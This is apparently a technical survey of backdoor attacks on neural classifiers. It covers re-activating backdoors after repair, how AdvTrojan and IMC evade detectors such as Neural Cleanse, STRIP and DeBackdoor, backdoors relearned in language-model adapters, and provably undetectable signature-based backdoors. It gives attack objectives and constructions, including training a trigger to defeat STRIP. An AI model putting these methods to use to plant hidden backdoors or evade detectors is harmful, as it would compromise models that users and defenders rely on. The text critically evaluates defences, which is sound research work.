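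Zhu and colleagues extended the attack to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. After a repair called CleanCLIP, the original triggers worked 26.84% of the time on average. The white-box attack raised this to 80.46%.

### The same attack on models without a backdoor

Zhu and colleagues also ran their attacks on classifiers that had never had a backdoor. One of the datasets, Tiny ImageNet, contains small photographs in 200 classes.

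| Network and dataset | White-box, no backdoor | White-box, repaired | Query-based, no backdoor | Query-based, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |

These results show that an ordinary adversarial perturbation would achieve most of the apparent re-activation behind the ResNet-18's high CIFAR-10 rates. The trigger has little effect on a model without a backdoor, so the perturbation must cause nearly all of the label changes. The attack still succeeds on such a model 85% of the time in the white-box setting. On a repaired model, it succeeds only about 9 percentage points more often when the attacker has the weights and 3 points more often when the attacker uses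 queries.

The evidence for a remnant is much stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the repaired model is 31 points more vulnerable to white-box attacks and 27 points more vulnerable to query-based attacks. The remnant may matter more there because reaching one chosen class out of 200 is harder without a backdoor.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack partly works on clean models, but conclude that repaired models are significantly more vulnerable. That is true on average, but not for every repair. On CIFAR-10, the white-box attack succeeded 84.77% of the time after i-BAU, about the same as on a clean model. The query-based attack succeeded 43.23% of the time after SAU, well below the clean model's 56.98%. However, both repairs train on adversarial perturbations, which could make a model more robust in general and so hide what remains of the backdoor.

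Another useful control is to add the perturbation to images without the trigger. If the perturbation still produces the target class, the attacker doesn't need the backdoor. A separate group ran both controls.

### Isolating the remnant

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) first tested repaired models by retraining them instead of changing their inputs. The retraining lasted five epochs and used 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the target label. It quickly restored the backdoor, raising the success rate by about 82 points on average in models repaired with ANP, a pruning method, and by about 85 in those repaired with FST. The success rate stayed low in clean models given the same retraining, so the repaired models must have retained something that made the backdoor easier to relearn.

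In an idealised repair called exact purification, the defender knows the real trigger and fine-tunes the model on triggered images with their correct labels. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 5% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor's success rate was 1.34% after this repair and only 2.22% after retraining. Real defenders rarely know the trigger, but the result shows that a repaired model can resist relearning the backdoor.

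An attacker usually cannot retrain the victim's model, so Min and colleagues tried to use perturbations to reproduce the effect of retraining. They trained a small network to generate a perturbation for each image, aiming to make the repaired model's output on the perturbed image match the retrained model's output on the original. No pixel could change by more than 16 on the 0-to-255 scale.

The first version of the attack also fooled clean models, so it was at least partly an ordinary adversarial attack. The revised version therefore penalizes perturbations that also fool the exactly purified model, which stands in for a clean one. MGHT uses a similar penalty to make its trigger depend on its backdoor.

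With the penalty, the average success rate on triggered images rose by 66.13 points across four CIFAR-10 backdoors and five repairs. The perturbations rarely produced the target class on images without the trigger. They also had little effect on clean models, even on images with the trigger. These results are the best evidence that a perturbation can revive a backdoor, because they show that the attack needs the trigger, the perturbation and a model that once had the backdoor.

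The formula Min and colleagues use for the attack requires the outputs of a retrained copy of the repaired model, and making that copy requires the model's weights or a good imitation of the model. Their description of the attack as using only queries therefore understates what it requires. When they computed perturbations for a model repaired one way and used them against models repaired in other ways, the average success rate was 32.1%. That figure is probably a better guide to what an attacker could do without knowing how the defender had repaired the model.

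### Alternative triggers

Re-activation adds something to the original trigger, but Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that an attacker may not need that trigger at all. A network reduces thousands of pixel values to a much shorter list of features, so many different images can produce nearly the same features. Other patterns might therefore have the same internal effect as the trigger, even if they look nothing like it.

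To find such patterns, they average the features of clean images, $\mu_{\text{clean}}$, and of the same images with the trigger, $\mu_{\text{trig}}$. The difference gives a "backdoor direction":

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

On 100 CIFAR-10 images, shifting each image's features along this direction by 0.6 of the trigger's usual effect raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90%. Shifting them by the full effect raised it to nearly 100%.

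Their feature-guided attack then uses PGD to change a clean image $x$ so that it maximises

$$-L(\theta, x, y_t) + \beta\, \varphi(x) \cdot d$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the image's feature vector. The first term favours the target class, and the second, weighted by $\beta$, favours features that lie along the backdoor direction.

On CIFAR-10, NAD reduced the original triggers' success rate to between 8% and 10%, but the feature-guided attack succeeded on 63% to 85% of images. After BAN, a repair that fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, the triggers had a success rate of 9% to 21% and the feature-guided attack had one of 74% to 87%. The feature-guided attack's success rates are high but below the "> 90%" that the paper's introduction gives for attacks on repaired models.

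Abad and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by training on the alternative triggers with their correct labels. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, these triggers still succeeded more than 95% of the time for three of the four backdoors. For the fourth, whose trigger differs for each image, the success rate fell to 17.76% on the ResNet-18 but only to 75.80% on a VGG-19.

The experiments show that these repaired models are easy to fool, but not that the backdoor is responsible. At one point, Abad and colleagues define the backdoor region as every set of features that the model assigns to the target class. A clean model also has such a region, because it must recognise genuine members of that class. Under this definition, any targeted adversarial perturbation counts as an alternative trigger. Abad and colleagues add the backdoor direction to rule out ordinary perturbations, but moving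 along that direction raises the target class's score, as ordinary targeted perturbations also do. In their comparison, targeted PGD without feature guidance produced similar alignment with the direction and similar success rates.

They confirmed that the original triggers have no effect on clean models, but they don't report a targeted attack on clean models. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that such an attack would often work. They used the same perturbation for every image and fooled clean CIFAR-10 models 85% of the time with a budget of about 13. The feature-guided attack tailors its perturbation to each image, and its budget went up to 32 in some tests. Attacking a clean model, or aiming at a class other than the backdoor's target, would show how much the backdoor adds.

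The results for exact purification add to this doubt. Min and colleagues found that models repaired this way didn't relearn the backdoor quickly. Abad and colleagues tested nearly the same repair, training on the real trigger with correct labels, and found that alternative triggers often still worked afterwards. The two groups used different training set-ups, but both results would make sense if the repair removed most of the backdoor and the alternative triggers are largely ordinary adversarial perturbations.

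Abad and colleagues suggest that defenders target the region in feature space rather than any particular trigger, but they don't build or test such a repair. BAN, which already works on the network's internal activity, didn't stop their attack.

### Repairs tested against re-activation

Dunnett and colleagues tested their own pruning repair, Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS), against a query-based version of Zhu and colleagues' attack. IMS learns two opposite masks. The first keeps the channels needed for clean images and removes those that seem to serve the backdoor, while the second does the reverse. IMS uses the second mask to create substitute triggers, then adjusts the first until those triggers no longer work.

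The test used GTSRB road signs, five backdoors and two network architectures. Each repair used 100 clean images per class. The attacker could make unlimited queries and computed a separate perturbation for each image.

| Repair | Mean re-activation success | Cases below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| IMS | 60.4% | 4 of 10 |
| FT-SAM | 61.1% | 3 of 10 |
| SAU | 40.3% | 7 of 10 |

Dunnett and colleagues write that IMS keeps the success rate of re-activation below 50% in half of the cases, but their detailed results show this in only four out of ten, with a fifth case at 51.03%. IMS did best against BPP, a backdoor that slightly reduces the number of colours in an image, where re-activation succeeded 19% and 28% of the time. For SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image, re-activation succeeded 98% and 94% of the time.

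This test did not include clean models for comparison. In Zhu and colleagues' GTSRB experiments, the query-based attack fooled clean models 50.87% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide because the networks and attack settings differ. Still, it suggests the backdoor may account for only a small part of the success against IMS and FT-SAM.

SAU's advantage is also limited mostly to attacks that aim for a particular label, and it hardly helps against an attacker who will accept any mistake. Under attack, all three repaired models correctly labeled only about a third as many images as the original model did without an attack. SAU's models made about as many errors as the others, but fewer of those errors assigned the target label.

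Adding random noise to every query makes the attacker's search harder but also lowers the model's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested this defense on models repaired by four methods. With noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, the model repaired with FT-SAM had a clean accuracy of only 70.12%, and the attack still succeeded 74.57% of the time.

Other researchers have tried to make the repair more thorough. Min and colleagues blended the weights of each repaired model with those of the original backdoored model. After exact purification, the backdoor stayed inactive until the backdoored model contributed more than 80% of the blend. With other repairs, the backdoor's success rate passed 20% soon after the backdoored model's share exceeded half. They concluded that ordinary repairs leave the weights too close to those of the backdoored model.

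Their repair, path-aware minimisation (PAM), pushes the weights further away. Let $W_0$ be the backdoored model's weights and $W$ the current ones. PAM minimises the loss at a point a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored model:

$$\min_W \; L\left(W + \rho\, \frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|}\right)$$

The training images include some with reconstructed triggers and correct labels. Because the model must classify these correctly even after a step back towards $W_0$, the repair has to continue past the point where the trigger first stops working. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack's average success rate after retraining was 4.55%. On Tiny ImageNet it was 7.48%, and clean accuracy fell by about 5 points. These results are for attackers who retrain the model, so they don't directly measure how well PAM resists perturbations.

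PAM also depends on how well the defender can reconstruct the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes PAM weak against backdoors that share many features with the ordinary classification task. The paper's alternative, BI-BAU, trains on perturbed images that the backdoored model assigns to the target class but a clean model would label correctly. This excludes ordinary adversarial perturbations that would fool both models. The defender has no clean model, so BI-BAU uses the model under repair as an estimate of one, and alternates between improving the perturbed images and improving the model. The researchers report that attack success rates remain low under re-activation attacks. With three earlier repair methods, including SAU, success rates mostly rose above 80% when the researchers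 retrained the repaired models on a few poisoned images.

Tests on larger models have also used retraining, rather than perturbations, to revive backdoors. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) repaired a backdoored adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a language model behaves. After the repair, the backdoor never worked, but one epoch of training on five poisoned examples restored its success rate to 100%. The same training had no effect on the original language model or on an adapter without a backdoor, so the backdoor was learned much faster where it had existed before.

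OrthoPurify, a repair that removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor appears to use, seems to slow this relearning in models that process both images and text. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), training on as few as 50 poisoned examples restored high attack success rates in models repaired by pruning, while the rate rose much more slowly in models repaired with OrthoPurify. The comparison doesn't include a model that never had a backdoor, so it is unclear how close OrthoPurify comes to complete removal.

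## Why a defence against one attack can miss the pair

A defender repairs a model only after deciding that something may be wrong with it. Detectors help by looking for a particular sign, such as a small pattern that changes every label, or a label that stays fixed while the picture changes. AdvTrojan avoids several of these signs because its trigger doesn't change labels by itself. IMC still produces them, but the attacker can weaken each one.

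### Searching for a trigger

Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that sends every input to one class. The defender doesn't know the target class, so the search tries each class in turn. For a candidate class $c$, it adjusts a mask $m$ and a pattern $t$ to minimise

$$\sum_i L\big(\theta,\; (1-m)\odot x_i + m \odot t,\; c\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

The first term pushes the model's output for every stamped image towards class $c$, and the second keeps the pattern small. In a model with an ordinary backdoor, the target class needs a much smaller pattern than the others because the trigger provides a shortcut. Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index, which measures how far a class's pattern size falls below the median relative to the typical spread between classes, and flags any class with an index above 2.

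AdvTrojan breaks two of the assumptions behind this search. First, its trigger on its own leaves labels correct. In the earlier invented example, the trigger raised the score for the correct label from 1 to 3.5, so a search for patterns that change labels would move away from it. Second, the attacker can aim for any wrong label, so no class has a shortcut that the others lack. Even if the search found the trigger together with a suitable perturbation, it would probably find similar patterns for other classes, so none would stand out.

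When Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their infected models, it flagged one of the ten classes on MNIST, one on FMNIST and none on CIFAR-10. They report false negative rates of 83.77%, 87.84% and 100%, respectively. These rates are percentages of attack images, although Neural Cleanse inspects models. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they converted flagged classes into these rates, but presumably they counted an image as caught if the model assigned it to a flagged class.

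Neural Cleanse clearly missed the backdoor on CIFAR-10, but the MNIST and FMNIST results are more ambiguous than those rates suggest. A user who rejects any model with a flagged class would have rejected both the MNIST and FMNIST models. Whether that counts as detection depends on how often Neural Cleanse flags a class in clean models of the same kind, which the paper doesn't report. If pattern sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of classes would exceed the threshold by chance, so about one in five clean ten-class models would have at least one flagged class. A single flagged class is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor.

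### Blending the input with other pictures

STRIP inspects inputs while the model is in use. It blends each incoming picture with several clean ones and records the model's predictions for the blends. If the incoming picture is clean, the predictions vary or become uncertain. An ordinary trigger usually survives the blending and keeps producing the target class. STRIP measures the difference with the entropy of the predictions,

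$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. With ten classes, the entropy is 2.30 if all are equally likely, and about 0.08 if one class has a probability of 99% and the others share the rest equally. STRIP flags inputs whose blends have unusually low entropy.

Liu and colleagues used 100 clean images for the blends and set the threshold so that STRIP wrongly flagged 2% of clean inputs. The table compares their results with figures that STRIP's designers reported for an ordinary backdoor.

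| Attack images that STRIP missed | MNIST | FMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTrojan | 80% | 93% | 100% |
| Ordinary backdoor | 1.1% | not reported | 0% |

At false positive rates of 5% and 10%, STRIP's lowest false negative rate was still above 30%. It may therefore have caught more than half of the attack images in the easiest case, but a system that wrongly flags one clean image in ten would be hard to use.

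The paper attributes the failure to the perturbation, which fits one particular image and so doesn't push every blend towards the same class. Blending probably also switches the backdoor off. If STRIP gives both pictures equal weight, as Pang and colleagues describe, it halves the strength of both the trigger and the perturbation. Against a black corner, the MNIST trigger would fall from 75% of full brightness to about 38%, well below the level that markedly changed the infected model's features.

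### Testing and certifying robustness

A defender who worries about perturbations rather than backdoors would test the model with PGD. An infected model does as well on this test as an adversarially trained one, because the defender doesn't know to add the trigger.

Randomised smoothing is a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and combines the model's predictions for them. If one label leads by a wide enough margin, no further change shorter than a certain length (again the root of the summed squares) can alter the result.

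Liu and colleagues made 100 noisy copies of each AdvTrojan image and kept the images with a guaranteed length above 0.4. They then measured accuracy among those:

$$\text{certified accuracy} = \frac{\text{number guaranteed beyond 0.4 and correct}}{\text{number guaranteed beyond 0.4}}$$

It was 0% on MNIST, 0% on FMNIST and 0.39% on CIFAR-10.

These figures don't contradict the guarantee, because the attack lies far outside it. An MNIST perturbation can change each of 784 pixels by 0.3, which gives a length of up to $0.3\sqrt{784} = 8.4$, or 21 times the guaranteed length. On CIFAR-10 the maximum is about 1.74, more than four times the guaranteed length, not counting the trigger. The guarantee also applies to the image that the model receives. If that image already contains the attack, smoothing can guarantee only that the wrong label is stable.

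Many ordinary perturbations with the same budget would also exceed the guarantee. The test has no control that uses a perturbation without a working trigger, so it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from combining the two attacks.

### Two defences left untested

Liu and colleagues also argue that two other defences, ABS and Februus, would fail, but they didn't run either of them.

ABS changes the activity of individual neurons and looks for any that sharply raise the score of one class. This works if the backdoor depends on one or a few neurons. According to the paper, AdvTrojan's trigger changes many neurons and the perturbation changes more, so ABS would have to scan an impractical number of combinations.

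That argument fits poorly with the paper's account of the attack. In the measurements, the trigger strengthened a fairly small set of features, and the paper's simplified network uses a single feature to control all the non-robust ones. If a real infected model had such a controlling feature, ABS could stimulate the right neuron. But the model would still label a clean image correctly, so ABS would find no suspicious change in the output. This seems a better reason to expect ABS to fail than the number of neurons involved.

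Februus finds the part of an image that most influences the prediction, removes it, and fills the gap with a generative network. Liu and colleagues conclude that Februus would have to regenerate almost the whole image, because the perturbation covers all of it. Removing the trigger alone may be enough, because that should restore the model's robustness, though this robustness was limited on CIFAR-10.

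Februus is less certain to remove the trigger, because the trigger doesn't favour any particular class. The paper's other objection, that the generative network is harder to train than a classifier, applies equally when Februus defends against ordinary backdoors.

### Moving the evidence between input and model

An IMC attacker can change the image more and the model less, or the reverse. Pang and colleagues tested how this choice affects three detectors, using attacks that reached 75% confidence in the target class. They didn't adapt the attacks to the detectors.

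Two of the detectors inspect the input. Manifold transformation uses networks trained on clean images to identify inputs that don't resemble those images. The other adapts randomised smoothing and flags an input based on the gap in probability between its two most likely classes.

The third detector, curvature profiling, looks for signs of poisoning in the model. Poisoning bends the decision boundary around the target image, so the gradient of the loss should change abruptly nearby. The detector estimates this change as

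$$\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \Delta z, y) - \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big\|^2$$

where $z$ has length 1 and follows the signs of the gradient, and $\Delta$ is a small step size. It then compares the values for suspect images with those for clean ones.

The table gives the detection rates on Mini-ImageNet, with the fidelity loss again relative to a purely adversarial attack.

| Detector | Fidelity loss 0 | Fidelity loss 0.35 |
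|---|---|---|
| Manifold transformation | 17% | 53% |
| Randomised smoothing | 16% | 47% |
| Curvature profiling | 63% | 44% |

An attacker who expects only one kind of detector can therefore put more of the change where that detector doesn't check. This helps less against a defender who uses both kinds. If manifold transformation and curvature profiling made independent errors, at least one would catch about 69% of the attacks with no perturbation ($1 - 0.83 \times 0.37$) and about 74% of those with the perturbation.

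This calculation is rough because the errors may not be independent, and because curvature profiling compares groups of images rather than judging each one. False alarms would also add up, and Pang and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates. On CIFAR-10 they found a compromise that kept all three detection rates fairly low. With a fidelity loss of 0.23, the rates were 29%, 43% and 29%, in the order of the table.

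They also tried to clean the poisoned models through adversarial training. On the skin-lesion dataset ISIC, PGD, an ordinary perturbation attack, succeeded less than 40% of the time against the retrained models, while IMC succeeded almost 80% of the time with a much smaller perturbation. The paper's text puts the difference at two orders of magnitude, but the perturbation limits in its table are 0.03 for PGD and 0.001 for IMC, a factor of 30. The factor was 15 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on Mini-ImageNet, and the two limits were equal on GTSRB.

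A perturbation budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest difference in pixel value that an 8-bit image file can store. An attack that needs so little perturbation must depend almost entirely on the poisoning. Adversarial training teaches the model to label images correctly when they are close to the training images, but IMC changes the label of a particular test image, which may be far from any training image. The ISIC result may therefore show mainly that adversarial training is a poor defence against poisoning.

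### Training an attack to pass a detector

TrojanNN\*, the version of IMC with a reusable trigger, gives the attacker a more direct way to avoid detection, which is to include the detectors in the training objective. Against Neural Cleanse, Pang and colleagues penalised the total of the mask values, since the search measures trigger size in the same way. Against STRIP, they replaced the specificity loss with

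$$\ell_s(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[H\big(f_\theta(\tfrac{1}{2}x' + \tfrac{1}{2}x'')\big)\Big]$$

where $x'$ is a triggered image, $x''$ is a clean one and $f_\theta$ gives the model's class probabilities. Minimising this loss raises the entropy of the blend, so a triggered image looks more like a clean one to STRIP.

On GTSRB, with a trigger 0.4 times as wide as the image, Neural Cleanse's anomaly index was more than 2 points lower for TrojanNN\* than for the original TrojanNN, and STRIP's F1 score was more than 0.3 lower. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most attacks and few of the inputs it flags are false alarms.

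Pang and colleagues reimplemented ABS and found that it detected TrojanNN on CIFAR-10 almost every time. When they added the quantity that ABS measures to the attack's objective, the detection rate fell to 40% at the same relative trigger size. Larger triggers were better at evading ABS, perhaps because they gave the attacker more pixels to adjust.

TrojanNN\* differs from TrojanNN in both its joint optimisation and its extra terms against detectors, so these comparisons can't separate the two effects. An attacker could also add a detector's score to the training loss of a backdoor with a fixed trigger, and comparing TrojanNN\* with that version would show how much joint optimisation contributes. To use such terms, the attacker has to know which detectors to expect, whereas AdvTrojan avoids Neural Cleanse and STRIP without including either in its training.

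### Combining STRIP with Neural Cleanse

If each detector misses part of the evidence, an obvious response is to combine them. Pang and colleagues built ensemble STRIP, which works as follows:

1. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger.
2. The detector stamps this trigger on a clean picture.
3. It blends the stamped picture with the incoming one, using several different weights.
4. It measures how much the entropy of the predictions varies between the blends.

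If the incoming picture has a trigger, both it and the stamped picture push the model towards the target class, so the entropy stays nearly constant. If the incoming picture is clean, the trigger dominates only when the stamped picture has most of the weight, so the entropy varies more.

The combined detector improved on ordinary STRIP by less than 0.2 against TrojanNN\*, with little gain for small triggers. Ordinary STRIP did better against the original TrojanNN. The paper attributes this to the combined detector being a compromise between the two detectors, which is unnecessary when the attacker hasn't optimised against either.

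Against AdvTrojan, ensemble STRIP missed every attack image on all three datasets at a 2% false positive rate, a worse result than STRIP alone on MNIST and FMNIST. Liu and colleagues explain that Neural Cleanse reconstructed a poor trigger, and stamping it on the clean picture only disturbed the blend. This is a weakness of feeding one detector's output into another. A defender who ran the two separately and acted on a warning from either would catch at least as many attacks as with STRIP alone, but with more false alarms.

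### A search designed for the pair

Liu and colleagues also gave the defender a better idea of what to look for. Their Adaptive Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern $t_p$ that leaves labels correct by itself but makes the model vulnerable to perturbations:

$$\min_{t_p} \; L\big(\theta, A_\theta(x+t_p), c\big) + L\big(\theta, x+t_p, y\big) + \|t_p\|_2$$

As before, $A_\theta$ is the PGD attack on the model, $y$ is the correct label and $c$ is a candidate target class. The first term favours patterns that let a perturbation produce class $c$. The second keeps the label correct without the perturbation, and the third keeps the pattern small.

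They ran the search several times from random starting points, and in a typical run no class came close to the warning threshold. Some classes had an anomaly index of zero because their patterns were larger than average. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because the method would then have flagged many classes in clean models. According to the paper, the search fails because few small patterns satisfy the first two terms together and because the perturbation makes the search space much larger.

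The design of the search may also cause the failure. Adaptive Neural Cleanse still compares classes with one another, but AdvTrojan's trigger weakens the model for all of them. Even if the search recovered the trigger perfectly for each of ten classes, the ten patterns could be similar in size and raise no warning.

The first term is also too strict. Most targeted perturbations on MNIST and FMNIST failed to produce the chosen class even with the real trigger, so the correct pattern would still leave this term high for many images.

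Finally, the loss may give the search little guidance until the pattern is close to the real trigger. The infected model's features barely respond to a faint trigger, so small improvements to a poor pattern might not lower the loss.

A defender could avoid the first two problems by searching for any small pattern that destroys the model's robustness, regardless of which wrong label results, and comparing its effect with that of the most effective pattern for a clean, adversarially trained model. Perturbations computed in advance on a separate vanilla model might keep the computation manageable, because they usually fooled the infected models when the trigger was present. The published experiments don't include this search, so the failure of Adaptive Neural Cleanse is not good evidence that the trigger can't be found.

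### Newer detectors

The researchers who designed AdvTrojan and IMC ran all of these tests themselves, mostly on defences from 2018 to 2020. Those defences have since done badly against some ordinary backdoors too. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them with a new detector, taking most of the older methods' results from an earlier study. The table shows detection rates for a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, with false positive rates of at most 5%.

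| Detector | Patch, all classes to one target | Patch, one class to one target | Colour filter, all classes to one target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 90% | 7% | 13% |
| STRIP | 89% | 0% | 10% |
| ABS | 37% | 56% | 21% |
| DeBackdoor | 100% | 88% | 100% |

An attacker can evade Neural Cleanse and STRIP by limiting an ordinary backdoor to inputs from one source class. AdvTrojan also evades both defences, but this doesn't show that an attacker needs an adversarial perturbation to escape detection.

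DeBackdoor inspects a model before use and needs only its outputs and a few clean images. The defender chooses a general type of trigger, such as a patch or a faint pattern over the whole picture, and the detector searches for the most effective example. It scores each candidate with a smoothed success rate,

$$\text{cASR} = \frac{1}{b} \sum_{x} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda\, \delta(x)}}$$

where $b$ is the number of images, $\lambda$ controls the smoothing, and $\delta(x)$ is the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class. The ordinary success rate changes only when a label flips, but this score also rewards smaller improvements. The search makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse candidate, which helps it avoid getting stuck. A final score above 95% normally indicates a backdoor.

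Popovic and colleagues call a high success rate "a core principle of all backdoor attacks", but AdvTrojan's trigger does not have one on its own. The eight types of attack they tested did not include AdvTrojan or IMC.

DeBackdoor would probably miss AdvTrojan even if its search found a pattern that combined the trigger with a perturbation shared by all images. With the trigger present, the infected model should behave like a vanilla model. The combined pattern should therefore score about as well as the best pattern for a vanilla model, which DeBackdoor is designed to classify as clean.

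Popovic and colleagues accept that their detector may miss a new kind of attack until someone adds a suitable trigger type. Adding one for AdvTrojan would require much more computation. The standard search tries 10,000 candidates on 32 images, which takes about 320,000 predictions per class. Running a 20-step attack on every image for each candidate would raise that to at least 6.4 million, and probably far more, because a defender who sees only the model's outputs must estimate each gradient from many queries.

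Detection looks more promising for jointly optimised triggers. LIRA, one of the eight attacks, resembles IMC in using joint optimisation. It trains the classifier together with a network that generates faint noise for each image. In the tests, DeBackdoor gave every LIRA model a higher score than any clean one, because LIRA's training had also made the models respond to fixed patterns. On CIFAR-10, the average score was 75.0% for LIRA models that sent all classes to one target and 15.8% for clean models. The usual 95% threshold would miss many of these LIRA models, so the defender would need to know to use a lower one.

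This suggests that DeBackdoor could detect TrojanNN\*, whose trigger works on any image. There is little for it to detect in basic IMC, because the attacker poisons the model for only one image.

### Whether the feature shift could expose the trigger

AdvTrojan's trigger shifts the infected model's features even when the label stays correct, so a detector that checks features might catch what a label-based detector would miss. Liu and colleagues could compare each image with a copy that lacked the trigger, but a defender receives only one version and would have to compare its features with those of other images.

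Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, describe a detector that makes this kind of comparison. At each layer $l$ of the network, it ranks a set of clean images by how close their features are to those of the incoming image. It then records $K_l(x)$, the rank of the closest one that belongs to the predicted class. The total change in rank across $N$ layers is

$$\text{CTD}(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N-1} \big|K_{l+1}(x) - K_l(x)\big|$$

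For example, an image of a bird might have ranks of 1, 2, 1 and 1 in four layers, a total change of 2. An image of a truck that an attack causes the classifier to label as a bird might have ranks of 40, 35, 10 and 1, a total change of 39, because its early features still resemble those of trucks. TED-LaST uses the full list of ranks, gives more weight to layers that separate the classes well, and compares each image only with clean images of the same predicted class.

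Mo and colleagues designed their defence for attackers who try to hide such differences. One trick they consider, which they call laundry, is to add triggered images with correct labels to the training data so that the model doesn't associate the trigger too strongly with the target class. AdvTrojan's training also uses correct labels for images that have the trigger but no perturbation.

TED-LaST had F1 scores of 93.7% and 92.9% against two CIFAR-10 attacks that combine laundry with weakened triggers during training, while STRIP had 8.2% and 1.9%. TED-LaST used 200 clean images per class and had a false positive rate of about 5%.

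These results make TED-LaST a plausible defence against AdvTrojan. It doesn't require a single target class or a trigger that survives blending, and a perturbed 7 that the model labels as a 9 might well resemble other 7s in the early layers. But the main experiments used backdoors whose triggers change labels without a perturbation, so they don't show how well TED-LaST would work against an attack that needs both.

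The attacker could also penalise unusual features during training, as Pang and colleagues did with the signs that other detectors use. This may work only up to a point, because the trigger has to change how the model processes an image to remove the model's robustness. It is not known how small that change can be while the attack still works. Even a successful detector of this kind would flag an attack only when an attack image arrived, so it would not help a user check a downloaded model before using it.

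## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

A better detector might catch AdvTrojan, since the ones that missed it may have looked for the wrong signs. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that an attacker can plant other backdoors that no practical test will find. The trigger is itself a small change to the input, computed with a secret key, so the attacker doesn't need a separate perturbation.

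In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate model, then secretly sells applicants instructions for altering a few details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the model approves the loan.

### What "undetectable" means

The definition starts from an honest training algorithm, Train, which returns a classifier $h$ with two labels, $+1$ and $-1$. The attacker has two procedures:

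- **Backdoor** replaces Train. It returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key.
- **Activate** takes any input $x$ and the key, and returns a nearby input $x'$ that receives the opposite label:

$$\|x' - x\| \le \gamma \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

The limit $\gamma$ plays the role of the perturbation budget. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ gives almost the same results on both kinds of classifier:

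$$\Big|\Pr\big[A(\tilde h) = 1\big] - \Pr\big[A(h) = 1\big]\Big| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in a security parameter $n$, such as the length of a signature. "Negligible" means the gap shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$.

In the black-box version of the definition, the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs. In the white-box version, the tester also has the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because a tester with the weights can also run every black-box test.

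Both versions cover tests designed to detect the particular attack. AdvTrojan is supported by experiments but not by a proof, and it would probably fail to meet even the black-box version. Its trigger is a small white square that can go in at most 1,024 places on a CIFAR-10 image, so a tester could try each one and check whether the model loses its robustness. An attacker could choose from a much larger set of triggers, but nobody has proved that this would make the backdoor undetectable.

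### Hiding a signature in the input

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a string of bits that someone computes from a message with a secret signing key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, but without the signing key it is infeasible to produce a valid signature for a new message. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Generate a signing key and a public verification key.
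2. Treat every input as three parts: a message $w$, one bit $y$ that encodes the label the attacker wants, and $n$ bits $\sigma$ where a signature could go.
3. Attach a component to the original classifier that checks whether $\sigma$ is a valid signature of $(w, y)$. If it is, this component decides the label. Otherwise the original classifier does:

$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

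4. To attack an input, set $y$, sign $(w, y)$ with the secret key and write the signature into $\sigma$.

The attack changes at most $n + 1$ bits, which can be a small part of a large input. An ordinary input almost never contains a valid signature, and a tester can't forge one. The two classifiers therefore agree on every input the tester can find, so the backdoored one is just as accurate as the original.

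This proof works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The backdoor is also "non-replicable", meaning that someone who collects many attacked inputs still can't attack a new one, because each signature is valid for only one message. By contrast, anyone who sees the trigger in BadNets or AdvTrojan can copy it.

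### What this means for robustness tests

Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers, meaning that no small perturbation can change their labels. If an attacker adds the signature component to one of them, every input has a nearby version with the wrong label, but only someone with the key can find it. PGD and every other efficient search will fail, just as they would on the original classifier. An AdvTrojan-infected model, by contrast, has to learn its apparent robustness, which only approximately matches a clean model's.

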